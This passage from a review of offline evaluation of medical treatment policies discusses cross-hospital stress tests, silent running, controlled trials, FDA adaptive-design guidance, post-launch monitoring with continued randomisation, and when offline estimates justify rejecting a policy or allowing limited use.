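Stress tests should include other hospitals and later years, ideally by training the policy on earlier years at some hospitals and evaluating it on later years at others. Most of the studies above split their data at random, and Zhao points out that such splits hide differences between institutions and changes in practice over time. Zhao also warns that a worst-case analysis is falsely reassuring if the changes it considers don't include the one that actually happens.

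#### Silent running and controlled trials

In silent running, the system makes recommendations for current patients but nobody sees or follows them. This shows whether the data arrive in time, how often an entry is missing and how often the policy disagrees with the doctors. It also supplies a sample of the hospital's contexts, which the analyst needs to estimate the density ratio. Silent running cannot show how patients would do under the policy.

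The next steps are limited decision support, where doctors see the recommendations, and a controlled trial. If the new drug's true gain in the invented trial is 0.12, a trial comparing it with the standard drug needs about 250 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The original 1,000 patients already gave a more precise estimate, but a controlled trial would measure what happens when doctors use the policy. They may ignore the recommendations, follow them too readily or grow tired of alerts. Zhao therefore wants studies to record how the system presents its advice, when doctors can override it and how the analysis treats those overrides. For low-risk interventions, such as phone messages, a micro-randomised trial can replace a conventional one.

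#### What regulators ask for

Gao and colleagues present offline evaluation as a way for developers to justify the performance and safety of a new medical device controller, which they note regulators may require before it is tested on patients. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which is difficult with a black-box policy.

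A team that wants to keep improving the policy during the trial also needs to plan those changes in advance. Varatharajah and Berry quote a draft FDA guidance that defines an adaptive design as a "prospectively planned opportunity for modification", meaning that investigators plan the changes before examining unblinded data. If an algorithm updates its treatment probabilities every week, the protocol should therefore specify the update rule.

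Zhao proposes that each study publish an "evidence card" that lists the study's assumptions, results and highest step reached. The card would stop readers from mistaking a simulation for a clinical result, but it is not a regulatory certificate.

#### Monitoring and withdrawal

Zhao recommends that monitoring after launch cover the treatments the policy chooses, outcomes overall and by subgroup, overrides and data quality. A large change should lead to a review, a return to the old policy or a new prospective study.

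A hospital can detect some changes in its patient population before any outcomes arrive. If it gives the new drug to everyone, the policy loses its advantage once more than half of the patients are older, which the hospital can see in its admission records. Falling outcomes are harder to interpret. If the success rate drops from 0.70 to 0.50, the cause may be an older population in which the standard drug would do better, or a sicker one in which both drugs do worse. If every patient gets the new drug, the hospital has no current patients on the standard drug for comparison.

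Continued randomisation solves this problem. Suppose the second hospital gives each younger patient the new drug with probability 0.8, and gives everyone else the standard drug. After 500 younger patients, about 400 have had the new drug and 100 the standard one. If the drugs work as they did in the trial, the standard error of the gain is 0.053, and the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.30. The hospital could decide in advance to withdraw the new drug if this interval includes zero. It would then have about a 3% chance of withdrawing the drug if it works as well as in the trial, and about a 2.5% chance of keeping it if it has lost its whole advantage. The drawback is that 100 patients get the standard drug, which means about 20 fewer successes if the new drug works as well as in the trial. To check the results more than once, the hospital would need the wider intervals of a confidence sequence.

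### Rejecting policies or justifying limited use

Researchers disagree about what an offline estimate can justify. One view is that it serves mainly to weed out bad policies. Zhao takes a similar position, arguing that offline studies can find promising treatment patterns and rule out policies that the data do not support, but that a high score on past data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. Caution also makes sense because wrongly accepting a policy harms patients, whereas wrongly rejecting one delays an improvement.

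Rejecting a policy also requires good data. Off-policy evaluation ranked random treatment for sepsis first rather than rejecting it. With an effective sample size of 1.6, an analyst can conclude that the data do not support a policy, but not whether the policy is good or bad.

Others think a good estimate can justify limited use. Oselio and colleagues suggest that health systems could compare treatment strategies "without waiting for outcomes from a clinical study", although they plan to validate their results clinically. Gao and colleagues argue that live testing can be expensive and take years, so offline selection should decide which policy each new participant starts on. Their results with students support this, but a poor teaching policy does less harm than a poor drug policy.

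The case for limited use of a policy depends on how easily a clinic can undo a mistake and, just as much, on whether the treatment probabilities are known. Zhao accepts cautious learning in live use for a low-risk message, but expects prior evidence and close oversight for a drug or a device. The case is reasonable for Drink Less, where the investigators set the probabilities, the effective sample size was large and a bad message does little harm. It is weak for the sepsis policies, which meet none of these three conditions.

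For the second hospital, the estimate is enough to reject giving the new drug to everyone, since the expected gain is −0.04 and older patients would probably do worse. It also supports a trial of the drug in younger patients. Their gain in the original trial was 0.20, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.26, and half of them received each drug, so overlap was good. The new drug's success rate in this group would have to fall from 80% to 60% to match the standard drug's.
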